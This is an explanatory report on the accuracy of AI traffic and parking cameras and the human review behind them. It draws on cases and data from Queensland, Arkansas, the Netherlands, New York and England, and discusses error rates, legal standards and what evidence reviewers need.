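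The auditors did credit the programme for its layers of human review, weekly checks and oversight board. The department accepted the recommendations, noted that the cameras predated the policy, and promised to carry out the missing assessment by 31 December 2025.

The transport minister, Brent Mickelberg, was more defensive in public. The motoring site WhichCar reported that he said the existing arrangements were "well-positioned to manage ethical risk". The auditors had used almost the same words, but added that the department had never assessed whether those arrangements were adequate.

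The department probably could not honestly complete the reliability part of an ethics assessment without an error rate for the whole process, including the human reviewers. The assessment will not by itself show that a particular fine was wrong.

### The picture and the legal test

The legislation that introduced Queensland's cameras also widened the phone offence. Previously, a driver had to be using a phone held in the hand. The ban now covers a phone in the hand or on the body, even if it is switched off. This is much easier to prove from a photograph, which can show where a phone is but often cannot show what the driver is doing with it.

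British law asks for more, as B P Collins explains.

| Question for the reviewer | Queensland | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| What must the object be? | A mobile phone | A phone or other device that can send or receive data |
| Where must it be? | In the hand or resting on the body | In the hand |
| Must the driver be using it? | No | Yes |

The same evidence can therefore be enough to establish an offence in Queensland but not in Britain. A clear view of a phone lying on the driver's lap, for example, would be enough only in Queensland. If the driver is holding the phone, a British reviewer would also need some sign of use, such as a lit screen or a thumb that moves between frames.

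British trial results don't show how often the pictures met that test. In six months on the M4 in Berkshire, a fixed camera detected more than 25,000 drivers holding phones, which is only half of the offence, and nearly 7,000 people without seatbelts. In July 2023, Hampshire and Thames Valley police used a camera van for a week on the A34 and A303, mainly to check commercial vehicles. They identified 86 drivers suspected of using a phone and 273 people suspected of not wearing a seatbelt. B P Collins doesn't give the number of vehicles that passed or the number of flags that reviewers rejected.

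A Queensland official may issue a fine on a reasonable belief that the driver committed the offence, but a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. A picture of a flat, dark object in a driver's hand could therefore justify the fine and still fail in court. That is roughly what happened in the case against Konrad Gallaher, the Queensland driver who brought an old iPod to his hearing.

Some legal presumptions help the prosecution. Brown and Raj report that Queensland and Victoria presume that the camera system was working correctly unless the driver proves otherwise. Under a further Queensland presumption about seatbelt photographs, a driver has to show that the passenger was wearing the belt properly. Neither presumption proves that an unidentified object is a phone, so a reviewer in Queensland who thinks "it could be a phone" should hesitate.

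### Wallets, laps and missing belts

In WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow*, traffic lawyer Avinash Singh says he has seen cameras mistake wallets, glasses cases and battery packs for phones. Singh's firm defends drivers, and he gives no numbers. It is also unclear how many of these flags became fines, and a flag that a reviewer rejects doesn't harm the driver. But such mistakes are plausible. Infrared pictures are grey, and something dark in ordinary light can look bright in them, so a reviewer can't rely on colour to recognise a leather wallet. A colour photograph or a view from another side might settle some cases. A battery pack can have almost the same shape as a phone, so the driver may have to produce it.

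Krista Campbell didn't need a better picture to settle her dispute, because she agreed that the phone was lying face-down on her lap, and in Queensland that is the offence. New South Wales has the same rule with a fine of A$423, about a third of hers, according to Young Witness' *Mobile phone and seatbelt detection camera program expanded*. Printing the wording of the rule beside the photograph would have helped Campbell. It would also have helped in Anthony's case, for the opposite reason, since an official who had to mark where the phone touched his body would have found no such point.

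Seatbelt offences are harder for reviewers to judge than phone offences. Nearly three-quarters of Queensland's seatbelt fines are for wearing a belt incorrectly, for instance with the shoulder strap under the arm. In 2022–23, 63% of the seatbelt fines that drivers received were for a passenger's belt. Reviewers therefore often have to trace a narrow strap across clothing on the side of the car that the camera sees less well.

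Brown and Raj list many reasons a seatbelt strap may be hard to see in a picture. It may have the same texture as a jacket, or lie under a scarf, a hijab or long hair. Strong sunlight can also turn part of the picture white. If the light exceeds what the sensor can record, adjusting the contrast later won't recover the strap, and only a picture with a different exposure or from a different angle could show it. Pearls and Irritations' *Monday mornings in Court Seven*, an opinion piece about Queensland court cases, reports the same problem on the passenger side in bright sunshine.

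Research on similar cameras is only somewhat reassuring. Brown and Raj cite studies from China, Malaysia, Turkey and Iran that reported accuracy of about 92% to 99%. But the Turkish researchers left out pictures taken between noon and 3 pm because of reflections, and a Queensland reviewer would find exactly those pictures difficult.

Brown and Raj's most serious allegation is that reviewers who cannot see the belt going over the shoulder assume it is under the arm, even when it isn't visible there either. They do not cite a document for this. The state has not published its review rules, and the hundreds of poor images they mention come from social media, where people with weak-looking evidence against them have the most reason to post. So the practice may be less common than they suggest. The state could respond to the allegation by publishing the rules. It could also let reviewers record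 "belt worn wrongly" and "belt not visible" separately, and issue a fine only for the first.

A photo does not show whether a driver has a medical reason for not wearing a seatbelt. James Lister, who chaired the parliamentary committee, described constituents who had been fined despite having such a reason. One constituent had kept a doctor's letter in the glove box for 38 years, and police officers had always accepted it, but the state now wanted a new form. Officials can find an exemption if it is in the department's records, but the review fails people who relied on explaining their reason to an officer instead of registering in advance.

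The problem is greater for passengers, because the officials may not know who the passenger is. In 2022 the consultants asked the department whether it could hide passengers' faces on the notices. The department refused, despite the intrusion on passengers' privacy, because the vehicle's owner needs to recognise the passenger to check whether an exemption provides a defence.

### How drivers get a fine withdrawn

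Western Australia withdrew many seatbelt notices after drivers asked for a review. The state issued nearly 54,000 notices from its AI cameras between 8 October 2025 and 17 April 2026, according to Lam (2026) in *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan*, a Vietnamese account based on Perth newspapers. About 3,400 people asked for a review, and officials withdrew more than 2,000 notices, which is consistent with the 60% success rate the state's minister gave for appeals. The state stresses that the withdrawn notices are less than 4% of the total.

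The 4% is no better a guide to the error rate than the 60%, because it rests on the assumption that everyone who paid was guilty, and some will have paid to avoid the trouble. A withdrawal also doesn't always mean that the reviewer misread the picture. Many of these cases involved passengers, often children, who had moved the strap under an arm or behind their back. The photograph may have been accurate, and the official may have accepted that the driver could not have noticed in time.

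One of the drivers was Elli Figomnari, a disability support worker who risked losing her licence over four notices. The cameras had photographed a passenger with a neurological disorder who was not wearing a seatbelt. Officials withdrew three of the notices after more than two months, although they had told her to expect a wait of six weeks. The people who checked the images beforehand had no way of seeing the relevant information, which was the passenger's condition.

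Going to court is harder for drivers in Queensland. Brown and Raj describe two appearances, one to enter a plea and another for the hearing, possibly hundreds of kilometres from home. The court asks whether the driver disputes the accuracy of the camera or its image. The prosecution can then bring in engineers from Acusensus in Melbourne, which Brown and Raj say costs A$8,000 to A$12,000, and a driver who loses may have to pay for this. An engineer's evidence that the camera worked would not answer a driver who says "that is my wallet", because that driver is disputing what the object in the image is.

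Many drivers presumably plead guilty when they learn of that risk. Brown and Raj warn that these pleas then make the cameras look more accurate than anyone has shown them to be. Drivers can ask for an online review without going to court, but Queensland mentions this option only on its speeding notices, not on its seatbelt notices.

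## Alerts sent to an officer at the roadside

On some American roads, the camera sends its pictures to an officer further along, who has moments to decide whether to stop the car. Arkansas does this in work zones on its interstate highways. Its highway police have used cameras there to catch speeding since August 2023, and in January 2026 they began using them to catch drivers holding phones. Two of the three cameras have the phone-detection software, according to KUAF's *ArDOT uses AI cameras to spot cell phone use in work zones* (2026). An officer must be there to issue any warning or ticket, so nobody receives a fine by post.

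Arkansas had to change its law to allow this. The law used to require an officer to be present with the camera and to write the ticket at the time and place of the violation. The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 707* (2023) allowed cameras in highway work zones and loosened that requirement. FindLaw's *Arkansas Code Title 27. Transportation § 27-52-111* now requires only that an officer issue the ticket at the time of the violation, so the officer can wait where it is safer to stop a car.

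### What reaches the officer

The Arkansas cameras come from Acusensus, which also supplies Queensland. Acusensus' *‘Heads Up’ Real Time* describes a trailer a few hundred metres before the waiting patrol cars. The officer receives photographs of the vehicle and its number plate, and a timer counting down to when the vehicle will pass. In North Carolina the pictures include a view down into the cab, and the troopers park more than half a mile away, according to Land Line's *North Carolina troopers aim to crackdown on distracted driving*.

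A car at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the officer has that long, less the time it takes to send the pictures. Arkansas officers wait at the end of the work zone, which may give them longer, depending on where the camera stands. The timer helps an officer find the right car in traffic, but it also adds pressure to decide quickly. An officer who is still unsure when it runs out should let the car go.

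The software also gives each image a "confidence level", according to an NBC News report quoted by The Western Journal. Neither Acusensus' description of the alert nor Moore's list of what his Minnesota officers receive mentions this level, so officers may not see it.

### When a picture justifies a stop

A picture of a phone in the driver's hand is enough in an Arkansas work zone, where using a handheld device is illegal and the department has set the system to look for held phones. It is also enough in Georgia, another state with Acusensus cameras, whose hands-free law forbids drivers to hold a phone. In North Carolina, car drivers may hold a phone but commercial drivers may not, so the highway patrol uses the cameras only on commercial vehicles.

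Under the US Constitution, an officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop a car, meaning specific facts suggesting that this driver broke the law. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) the Supreme Court said that this standard can be met at well below a 51% likelihood. Arkansas courts have often asked for probable cause, a somewhat higher standard, when the stop is for a traffic offence. A clear photograph of a phone in a driver's hand should meet either standard. A flag alone is much weaker evidence, especially if only a few in a hundred are right, as in Queensland and Victoria. The legal basis for the stop therefore depends largely on the officer looking at the picture, even if only for a few seconds.

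After the car stops, a driver who was holding a wallet can show it to the officer. The officer can also see whether a phone holder is fixed to the windscreen, read a doctor's letter about a seatbelt, and check that the car is the one in the photograph. Dave Parker, the department's spokesman, told KUAF that AI is "not perfect" and that a driver's explanation may lead to a warning instead of a ticket.

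This check works better for some mistakes than for others. A guilty driver can put the phone away before the car stops, and finding a phone in the car proves little because nearly everyone carries one. An innocent driver whose hand was empty, like Tim Hanssen in the Netherlands, has nothing to show the officer that would prove it. The officer then has to rely on the photograph again, but can look at it for longer. An innocent driver who persuades the officer has still been stopped by the police, but the stop is over in minutes, while a mistaken fine can take months to undo.

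UCA News, citing the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, reports that officers in Arkansas have issued 571 warnings and 70 citations since mid-January. These counts may include speeding, which the same cameras also detect. The totals don't separate warnings from officers who were sure of the offence but chose to be lenient from warnings given because the officer had doubts.

### Deleted pictures and uncounted mistakes

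Parker told Carscoops that Arkansas's system deletes camera images the same day unless an officer keeps them for court. The state doesn't track false positives, so nobody can tell how often officers receive a picture of an innocent driver.

The deletion rule protects drivers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution points out that these cameras photograph every driver who passes, and most of those people have done nothing wrong. The ACLU argues in *‘Smart’ Cameras Are Now On the Lookout For Distracted Drivers in Australia* that such cameras allow surveillance on a scale no police force could manage with officers. Acusensus also offers alerts for number plates on a wanted list, so the same equipment could be used for other purposes. If the pictures are deleted by evening, a detective can't ask for one the following week, as one did in the Netherlands. TechRadar reports that some people in Mississippi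 were not satisfied even by a promise that AI cameras would lead to no tickets.

Without a count of mistakes, the state can't tell whether a software update has made the flags worse, or whether one officer accepts pictures that another would reject. If an officer stops a driver and then releases them, the driver may also have no picture to support a complaint.

Research in Alabama gives some idea of what Arkansas might find if it counted. The Auburn University Transportation Research Institute ran Acusensus trailers there in early 2025. Human reviewers confirmed 9,686 of 30,505 phone flags (32%) on trucks and other commercial vehicles, and 30,030 of 50,795 (59%) on other vehicles. Those shares are far higher than Queensland's 5%, partly because phone use was common. Reviewers confirmed it for nearly 9% of the non-commercial vehicles. Arkansas might get different results because its settings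 and traffic may differ. The institute notes that police who stop cars in real time need settings that keep false alarms low.

The institute also staged offences on a test track, where it knew what each driver was doing. This is the kind of test Queensland's critics wanted.

| Staged offence | Times staged | Flagged by the software | Left after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, commercial vehicle | 288 | 202 (70%) | 154 (53%) |
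| Phone, other vehicle | 352 | 294 (84%) | 56 (16%) |
| Seatbelt, commercial vehicle | 592 | 485 (82%) | 3 (0.5%) |
| Seatbelt, other vehicle | 673 | 614 (91%) | 88 (13%) |

The reviewers rejected most of the real offences the software found. The institute doesn't explain why, but its written rules for reviewers may explain the seatbelt cases. Under those rules, reviewers answer "no offence" when clothing hides the belt or buckle and leaves doubt about whether the driver is wearing the belt correctly. This is fair to the accused, but it lets many offenders go.

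More worryingly, among drivers who weren't using a phone, 6.7% in commercial vehicles and 7.7% in others were still flagged as phone users after the review. The test plan included other kinds of distraction, so these drivers were probably harder to judge than drivers in ordinary traffic. Even so, the results show that a human check can discard many true flags and still let false ones through. An Arkansas officer with a few seconds per picture might do better or worse, and the state has no figures to show which.

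### A record without pictures

Like the Dutch police, Arkansas could delete the pictures and still count the mistakes. The officer could record each decision with one tap, and the system could fill in the rest of the record.

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Start of session | Site, date, weather, software version and threshold |
| Each flag | Phone or seatbelt; officer accepted it, rejected it or ran out of time |
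| Each stop | Offence confirmed, different object, empty hand, phone in holder, belt worn properly, valid exemption, or could not tell |
| End of session | Number of vehicles and number of flags |

The record would contain no face, number plate or exact time. The state could publish only monthly totals, so that no one could work out who was stopped on a quiet day.

Suppose a session produces 200 flags. The officer rejects 120, runs out of time on 20 and accepts 60, then stops 40 of those 60 drivers. Four of the 40 turn out to have been holding something else, so the officer misread about one in ten accepted pictures. If the error rate was the same for the 20 drivers who weren't stopped, and every rejection was correct, about 54 of the 180 flags the officer judged were real offences, a precision of 30%.

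Totals of warnings and tickets can't provide these figures. Kurrant's *Arkansas Deploys AI-Powered Cameras to Detect Distracted Drivers in Work Zones* reports that a Minnesota police department using the same equipment detected 10,000 violations in a month and issued 300 warnings or citations. The other 9,700 could include both false flags and offenders who drove past while the officer was busy with someone else.

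The main weakness of such a record is that officers would be judging their own stops. An officer who has just stopped a driver has a reason to write "confirmed", so "could not tell" has to be an acceptable answer. The record would also miss offenders whom the software never flagged. Occasional tests on a closed track with consenting drivers would help with both problems without using pictures of the public.

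Arkansas already counts some outcomes. Vines, in *Speed Safety Cameras*, reports that the speed cameras have led to 6,794 warnings and 1,373 citations since August 2023. But the law forbids keeping camera "data" unrelated to a ticket, a warning or an investigation, and a cautious official might think this includes a count of rejected flags. A sentence in the law permitting anonymous totals would remove that doubt. The totals would also help in court. Nott, in *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, suggests that defence lawyers ask how the system was configured and what human review took place.

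### Whether drivers feel heard

Having an officer at the roadside may also make the encounter feel fairer to the driver. People accept a decision more readily if the authority lets them speak, treats them with respect, is neutral and seems to have good motives. Researchers call this procedural justice. In *Camera or cop*, Truelove, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared police officers with cameras that detect phone use on these points in Australia. They interviewed 26 Queensland police officers and surveyed 292 drivers in 2021 and 2022.

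The officers said they asked drivers to explain themselves, especially whether there was an emergency. One driver claimed that his mother-in-law had just died. When the officer asked for her name and the hospital, the driver told him to write the ticket. But several officers said they never give just a warning for phone use, because the police class it as a life-or-death offence. A driver's explanation may therefore rarely change the result in Queensland, whereas Arkansas officers give warnings freely.

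In the survey, drivers imagined being fined for using a handheld phone, once by an officer and once by a camera, and answered seven questions about each case on a five-point scale. The table gives each difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

| What drivers expected | Difference in favour of the officer (*d*) |
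|---|---|
| Respect | 0.34 |
| Politeness | 0.32 |
| Being listened to | 0.30 |
| Confidence in the decision | 0.30 |
| Fairness | 0.22 |
| A chance to give their views | No significant difference |
| Trustworthy motives | No significant difference |

Drivers thought an officer would listen better, but didn't think they would have more chance to speak. Truelove and colleagues suggest that few drivers have been stopped for using a phone, so many may not know that they could explain themselves. Only six of the 292 had received a phone fine from an officer and three from a camera, so the answers are mostly expectations, and real stops may go better or worse. The researchers recruited through social media and among psychology students, and nearly two-thirds of the sample were women.

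They also don't show how accurate the decisions are. Drivers trusted officers more than cameras to decide correctly, and some of the officers interviewed thought they made fewer mistakes than the cameras, but Truelove and colleagues knew of no study that had compared the two. The courtesy of an officer or a letter doesn't show whether the driver committed the offence. Listening improves accuracy only if the officer acts on what the driver says, for instance by looking at the wallet.

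The survey compared an officer with a camera and did not include the American mixture of the two. Fines sent by post may also be able to reproduce some of the officer's manner. Truelove and colleagues cite a Queensland experiment in which drivers caught speeding by a camera received a letter based on the principles of procedural justice. Recipients over 25 were 11% less likely to commit another speeding offence within a year.

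Attitudes to the cameras also vary by region. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, analysed 601 of 720 responses to an online survey, about 200 each from China, Europe and the United States. Participants rated traffic cameras watched by people, cameras with AI that detects violations, and AI cameras that also display offenders' names and faces on public screens. On a seven-point scale, Americans' acceptance fell from 4.86 for cameras watched by people to 3.74 for cameras with AI detection (*d* = 1.13), and Europeans' fell from 4.93 to 4.00 (*d* = 0.93). Chinese participants' acceptance hardly changed, from 4.99 to 5.04. The cameras that displayed names and faces were the least accepted in all three regions.

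Americans and Europeans also rated the AI version as less capable of making roads safer, while Chinese participants' ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. Participants judged a picture and a short description with no error rates, so their ratings reflect what they expect of AI rather than how well any camera works. They read that security officers acted on the AI's information, but not whether the officers checked it first, so the survey can't show whether having an officer look at the photograph, as in Arkansas, would make Americans more willing to accept the cameras.

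## Errors the picture does not show: parking, bus-lane and motorway cameras

A clear photograph can lead to a wrong accusation. The car is standing in the paid bay or passing the camera at the speed shown, but the driver is innocent because of something outside the picture, such as a permit, a delivery in progress or the limit on an overhead sign. Tim Hanssen's empty hand was visible in the photograph, but a reviewer can't find these errors by looking harder. A reviewer who works from photographs also can't ask the driver what happened, as an officer who stops a car in Arkansas can.

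### How a Dutch scan car accuses a parked car

Dutch municipalities treat paid parking as a tax. A driver who hasn't paid receives a parking charge, which is legally an additional tax assessment. Its costs were capped nationally at €78.80 in 2025. At least 40 municipalities look for unpaid parking with scan cars, which use cameras to read number plates as they drive past. One supplier says its car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour.

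Gemeente Den Haag's *Werkprotocol Fiscaal Handhaven* (2022), released with the city's 2021 privacy assessment, describes the steps in The Hague. The driver of the scan car switches on the roof cameras with paddles beside the steering wheel. Software reads each plate, and the cameras take up to nine photographs of the car and its surroundings. The system waits 15 minutes to give someone who has just parked time to pay. It then searches the National Parking Register, a database of permits and payments, for a right to park at that place and time. If it finds one, it deletes the photographs within 24 hours; otherwise, it sends the plate and photographs to a reviewer in an office.

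The reviewer can issue a charge, close the case or ask a colleague to go and look. An open boot or people standing beside the car are reasons to send someone. If the car has gone by the time the colleague arrives, the city issues no charge. If the city does issue a charge, the system stores the plate, photographs, time and place in what The Hague calls an "Evidence Pack".

The software checks only whether the plate has a right to park. Even when that check is correct, the charge can be wrong, because Dutch law does not count every stationary car as parked. The definition excludes the time a driver needs, and uses, for immediately loading or unloading goods or letting passengers in or out. A still photograph shows neither how long the car has been there nor why. An open boot is a good clue that someone is loading or unloading, but a courier delivering a parcel upstairs may leave a closed,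 empty van that looks the same as a parked one.

The type of bay matters too. At charging points marked with a cross, The Hague can issue a parking charge to a driver who has plugged in but not paid for parking. If the car isn't plugged in, the driver has committed a traffic offence, which takes precedence. A court would then cancel the parking charge, according to the city's instructions. The reviewer therefore has to check for the cross and the cable as well as the number plate.

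### What "more than 10% wrong" measures

*Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the best-known figures on wrong charges. It estimates that scan cars make 250 to 375 million scans a year, leading to 3 to 5 million charges, and that more than 10% of those charges are wrong. The authority sent questions to ten municipalities and received answers from nine that used scan cars. It then scaled up their figures on charges and objections by population to cover the country's 40 largest municipalities.

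The authority based its estimate of wrong charges on the share that municipalities cancelled after an objection, about 10%, rather than re-examining a sample of charges. It reasoned that the true share must be higher, because some people who receive a wrong charge never object.

An example in the study shows how much the estimated error rate depends on wrong charges that nobody contests. On average, 1,000 scans led to 11 charges, two objections and one cancellation, so 9% of charges were cancelled. The authority assumes that one further charge was wrong but uncontested, which would make two of the 11 wrong, or 18%. The study gives 15%, apparently because it uses a different rate elsewhere, of one charge for every 75 scans. The data support "about 10% cancelled" fairly well, but they can't show how far above that the true error rate lies.

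According to Blik op Nieuws' *AP*, the authority also announced that 40% to 62% of people who object to a charge win. This is not the share of all charges that are wrong, since most people never object. DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) reported that just 40% to 62% of motorists "stay the course" and get the fine annulled, which wrongly suggests that the others gave up, when in fact the municipality rejected their objections.

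A newspaper survey of 18 municipalities found similar results. Drivers contested 18% of charges, and about half of those were withdrawn, according to NL Times' *Thousands of parking tickets from camera scanning cars withdrawn per year*. Autovisie's *Scanauto’s maken veel fouten* reports from the same survey that one charge in nine was withdrawn overall. Some withdrawals followed a misread plate or a wrong GPS position, but several municipalities said that many drivers had mistyped their own plate when paying.

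The error rate depends heavily on whether a charge counts as wrong when the driver accidentally paid for the wrong plate. *Zuverlässigkeit von Scan-Fahrzeugen in Amsterdam (2025)* (2026), a chart by the German transport think tank Agora Verkehrswende, uses the city's own data. Amsterdam made about 62 million checks in the year, and 1.2% of them led to a charge, which implies roughly 744,000 charges. Drivers contested 17.7% of the charges, and the city accepted 63.9% of their objections, or about 83,000. The last column below compares the accepted objections with the total number of charges.

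| Why Amsterdam accepted the objection | Share of accepted objections | Approximate number | Share of all charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's mistake, forgiven as goodwill | 81.1% | 67,300 | 9.0% |
| Error in the scan or in interpreting it | 8.4% | 7,000 | 0.9% |
| Error in the permit database or in sending data | 7.6% | 6,300 | 0.8% |
| Other error | 2.9% | 2,400 | 0.3% |

If drivers' forgiven mistakes don't count as wrong charges, the share of charges known to be wrong falls from 11% to about 2%. But the city sorted these cases itself and has an interest in blaming drivers. The chart also doesn't show which category the city used for people who were loading. And a driver who paid the full amount but got one letter of the plate wrong has not really evaded the tax, so it would still be better to find the mistake before sending a charge.

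Agora's chart also gives the scan cars a reliability of 99.9%, measured across all checks. The arithmetic is fair, but about 61 million of those checks found a valid right to park and led to no charge. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns municipalities against relying on such figures. It recommends the false discovery rate, which is the share of charges that are wrong, or 100% minus the precision of the whole process, including the human review. The choice of figure may soon matter in Germany as well, where a recent change in the law allows scan cars nationwide. Agora Verkehrswende's *Neue Rechtsgrundlage für Scan-Fahrzeuge ermöglicht effizientere Parkraumkontrollen, mehr Fairness und mehr Verkehrssicherheit* (2026) presents Amsterdam as a success.

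To find the real error rate, a municipality would have to investigate a sample of cases in which people paid without objecting, as the Dutch authority recommends. Only one of the nine municipalities reported both an internal and an external audit of its scan cars. The authority is inconsistent about whether scan cars have increased the share of wrong charges. In its conclusions, it says that the share is rising sharply, but in an earlier chapter it says that the data are too incomplete for a comparison with enforcement without scan cars.

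### From the office or at the kerb

In all nine municipalities a person checks each flag before a charge goes out, but often without visiting the car. According to the study's main text, reviewers always decide from an office in four municipalities, send someone if the case is unclear in three, and always send an officer in two. According to its appendix, five work only from an office and four send someone in unclear cases, so the exact split is uncertain.

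Reviewers in an office see several photographs and the plate as the software read it. Many also see the make, model or colour registered for that plate, which gives them an easy and effective check on the plate reader. If the photograph shows a grey van and the registry lists a red hatchback, that suggests the plate was misread. As far as descriptions of the screen show, the Dutch phone-camera officer who stopped checking plates did not have these registry details.

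Some reviewers also see earlier charges for the same car, which can mislead them. Five charges in a week may mean that the driver never pays, or that the municipality failed to record a permit. One person in the study received nine wrong charges and a wheel clamp after the municipality did not properly save a new number plate the person had reported.

The reviewers have no time limit, but the study cites a report by AT5, an Amsterdam broadcaster, that they judge dozens of images a minute. At that speed they can still notice an open boot, but a disabled parking card is harder to spot because it is a piece of paper behind the windscreen. The card belongs to a person, not a car, so the register doesn't normally link it to a plate. If it isn't visible in the photographs, neither they nor the register will show that the driver had a right to park.

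Amsterdam's procedure, as published in 2023, gave an inspector four photographs to check for loading or another exception, and sent someone to the street in cases of doubt. City of Amsterdam's *Tax enforcement*, an entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register last changed in July 2026, describes the current version, which follows the same sequence. Staff of the parking company P1 check photographs of the surroundings for loading, unloading or a queue at a traffic light, and check that the software read the plate correctly. If they are unsure, an inspector goes to the car. The entry doesn't specify how many photographs they see. It states that the scan cars also enforce the ban on stopping on the pavement, so reviewers have another rule to apply.

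The city describes the system as low-risk and names a misread plate as the main danger. To address this, it lets drivers view the photographs on a website and object within six weeks. This works well for a misread plate, because the driver can see that the car in the picture is someone else's. It helps much less if the driver was unloading a washing machine, because the photograph only confirms that their car was parked there.

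An inspector at the kerb can walk round the car, read the card behind the windscreen and talk to the person carrying boxes. The inspector also arrives after the scan, so if the car is still there twenty minutes later and nobody has been near it, the driver is less likely to be loading. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore advises municipalities to send people out more often. But visiting every flagged car would lose much of the speed that makes scan cars attractive, and some drivers who owe the tax would leave before anyone arrived.

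Sending an inspector only when the reviewer has doubts is cheaper, and probably the best compromise for most places. But the reviewer has to notice a reason for doubt, and the courier's closed van doesn't provide one. A municipality could test how much this matters by also sending inspectors to a random sample of cars whose cases looked clear. If the inspectors often found someone unloading, the office check would need to change.

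Schilder soon raised the study in parliament, asking ministers whether so many errors made a prior human check necessary and whether citizens too often have to prove the government's mistake themselves (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). The minister responsible, Heerma, replied that municipalities run their own parking enforcement and that, according to the study, an employee already checks each result before a charge goes out (Gemeente.nu, *(Onterechte) parkeerboetes door scanauto’s zijn primair verantwoordelijkheid van gemeenten*, 2026). The wrong charges had therefore already passed the kind of check Schilder asked about, so it is more useful to ask what information the employee lacked.

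### What to send with the photographs

Some of the missing facts are already in a database, but someone has to go to the kerb or take another picture to find the others.

| What the reviewer doesn't know | What the evidence package could include |
|---|---|
| The driver was loading or dropping someone off | A second set of photographs taken some minutes later, or a note from an inspector's visit |
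| The driver paid for a mistyped plate | A notice that someone paid for a nearly identical plate, in the same area and at the same time |
| A disabled parking card was in the car | A close-up of the windscreen, and the register's record of plates linked to a card |
| The register was missing a permit or payment | A repeat search later that night, and the number of recent charges for this car |
| The GPS put the car in the wrong street | A map of the recorded position beside a photograph of the street |
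| A special rule applies to the bay | The type of bay from the municipality's parking map, and a photograph of the sign |

Several of these already exist in some form. Holders of a disabled parking card can link the card to up to three number plates with an app called Parken Plus, but this does not help people who struggle with apps. Some parking companies repeat the register search at night, in case the register was out of service during the day. The Hague connects its cameras to a digital parking map.

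Unlike the other suggestions, searching for a nearly identical plate would involve looking at other people's payments. The reviewer would need to know only whether there was a match, not the other plate. A match wouldn't prove a typing error, since two cars with similar plates can park in the same street, but it would be a reason to wait or to ask the driver for a receipt before issuing a charge. If typing errors make up a large part of the mistakes that Amsterdam forgives, the search could prevent tens of thousands of objections a year.

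A count of recent charges works best if it triggers an automatic response. Five of the nine municipalities had what the Dutch authority calls a circuit breaker, a limit or alarm that stops charges from piling up. One municipality allows a single charge a day, and another alerts an employee at the third charge. The authority considers one large city's limit of five a day too loose to protect anyone, because a driver could collect 15 charges in under three days and have two weeks to pay them. In early 2025, seven of the nine municipalities required people to pay while their objections were pending. Some have since changed this.

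Drivers need some of the same information as reviewers. At the time of the survey, none of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car in the letter announcing a charge, and only one told drivers that they could see the photographs. The authority suggests that the letter should explain how the municipality established that nobody had paid, and what part a person played in the decision. Details of the register search would be especially useful, because a driver could compare a line such as "no payment found for AB-123-C in zone 12 at 14:05" with the receipt in a parking app and find a wrong character in the number plate in a few seconds.

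Dutch design researchers Alfrink, Keller, Doorn and Kortuem (2023) explored a more ambitious answer in *Contestable Camera Cars*. They made a concept video of a municipal camera car designed to be contestable, meaning that people affected by its decisions can understand, dispute and overturn them. The design follows a framework that calls for explanations of what the system does, human review on request and tools that let outsiders examine it. They then showed the video to 17 civil servants who worked with AI in a large north-western European city, and interviewed them about the obstacles to building such a system.

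The interviews revealed three main problems. The people who take part may not represent everyone affected. A new channel for disputes has to fit in with the city council and other existing democratic institutions. And the city needs enough skilled staff to respond and to change the system. The civil servants were discussing an imaginary car, so the interviews can't show whether drivers would win more cases or errors would become rarer.

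Parking charges illustrate all three. People with poor digital skills may be more likely to make a mistake when paying and less likely to object online. City councils are supposed to supervise the scan cars, but private companies do much of the work in most of the municipalities surveyed. The lack of capacity to respond may be the most damaging. The Dutch authority found that some errors recurred for several years, although people kept objecting. The municipalities concerned were cancelling individual charges without correcting the cause. An objection form could ask for the missing fact by category, such as loading, disabled card or wrong plate, so that someone can count the answers and see which source of error to fix first.

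### New York: the rule at the kerb

In New York, the camera evidence did not show which rule applied at a particular place. The city's public transport authority has cameras on buses that record vehicles blocking bus lanes and bus stops, or double-parked along the route. The system sends video, photographs, the number plate, the time and the location to city staff, who review them before a ticket goes out. In 2024, a configuration error led to wrong tickets for about 3,800 drivers, and the reviewers did not catch it.

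A configuration error is a mistake in the settings that control where, when and how the software enforces a rule. The software may detect the vehicle correctly and still apply a rule that isn't in force there. The reviewer then sees a clear video of a vehicle standing beside a bus route and a claim that this was illegal. If the reviewer assumes the settings are right and checks only what the vehicle did, all of these tickets will look correct.

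A wrong setting affects every vehicle at the site. Adding another reviewer would do little good, because the error misleads every reviewer who relies on the same evidence package.

To catch such a mistake, the reviewer needs the rule's exact wording, the hours when it applies, the date enforcement began and the stretch of kerb it covers. The package should also include a photograph of the nearest sign, taken on the same trip. The map and the sign are separate sources, so if they disagree, one of them is wrong. A reviewer who saw only the system's own setting, even in plain language such as "no standing, 7 am to 7 pm", would have nothing to compare it with.

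Reviewers who judge one case at a time are also likely to miss patterns. If a stretch of road that normally produces five tickets a day suddenly produces sixty, each ticket could look convincing, but the total should raise suspicion. The reviewer's screen could show the jump in a count by location, and the system could hold back all tickets from that location until someone had compared the settings with the street. This would be less useful at a new site, which has no normal level yet, but a member of staff could travel the route before the first ticket goes out and compare every sign with the map.

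### England: the sign had already changed

On some motorways and main roads in England, electronic signs raise and lower the speed limit, and cameras must enforce whatever limit the signs show. National Highways, the government company that runs these roads, admitted in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) that there was sometimes a delay of only seconds between the signs and the cameras. As a result, some cameras flagged drivers who were not speeding after the limit had changed.

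Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025) gives the example of a driver doing 40 mph under a 40 mph limit. The sign changes to 50 and the driver speeds up to 50, but the camera is still enforcing 40. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* reports a delay of about ten seconds and says the fault affected 154 cameras, including all the variable speed cameras on smart motorways. According to LBC, a software update caused the fault.

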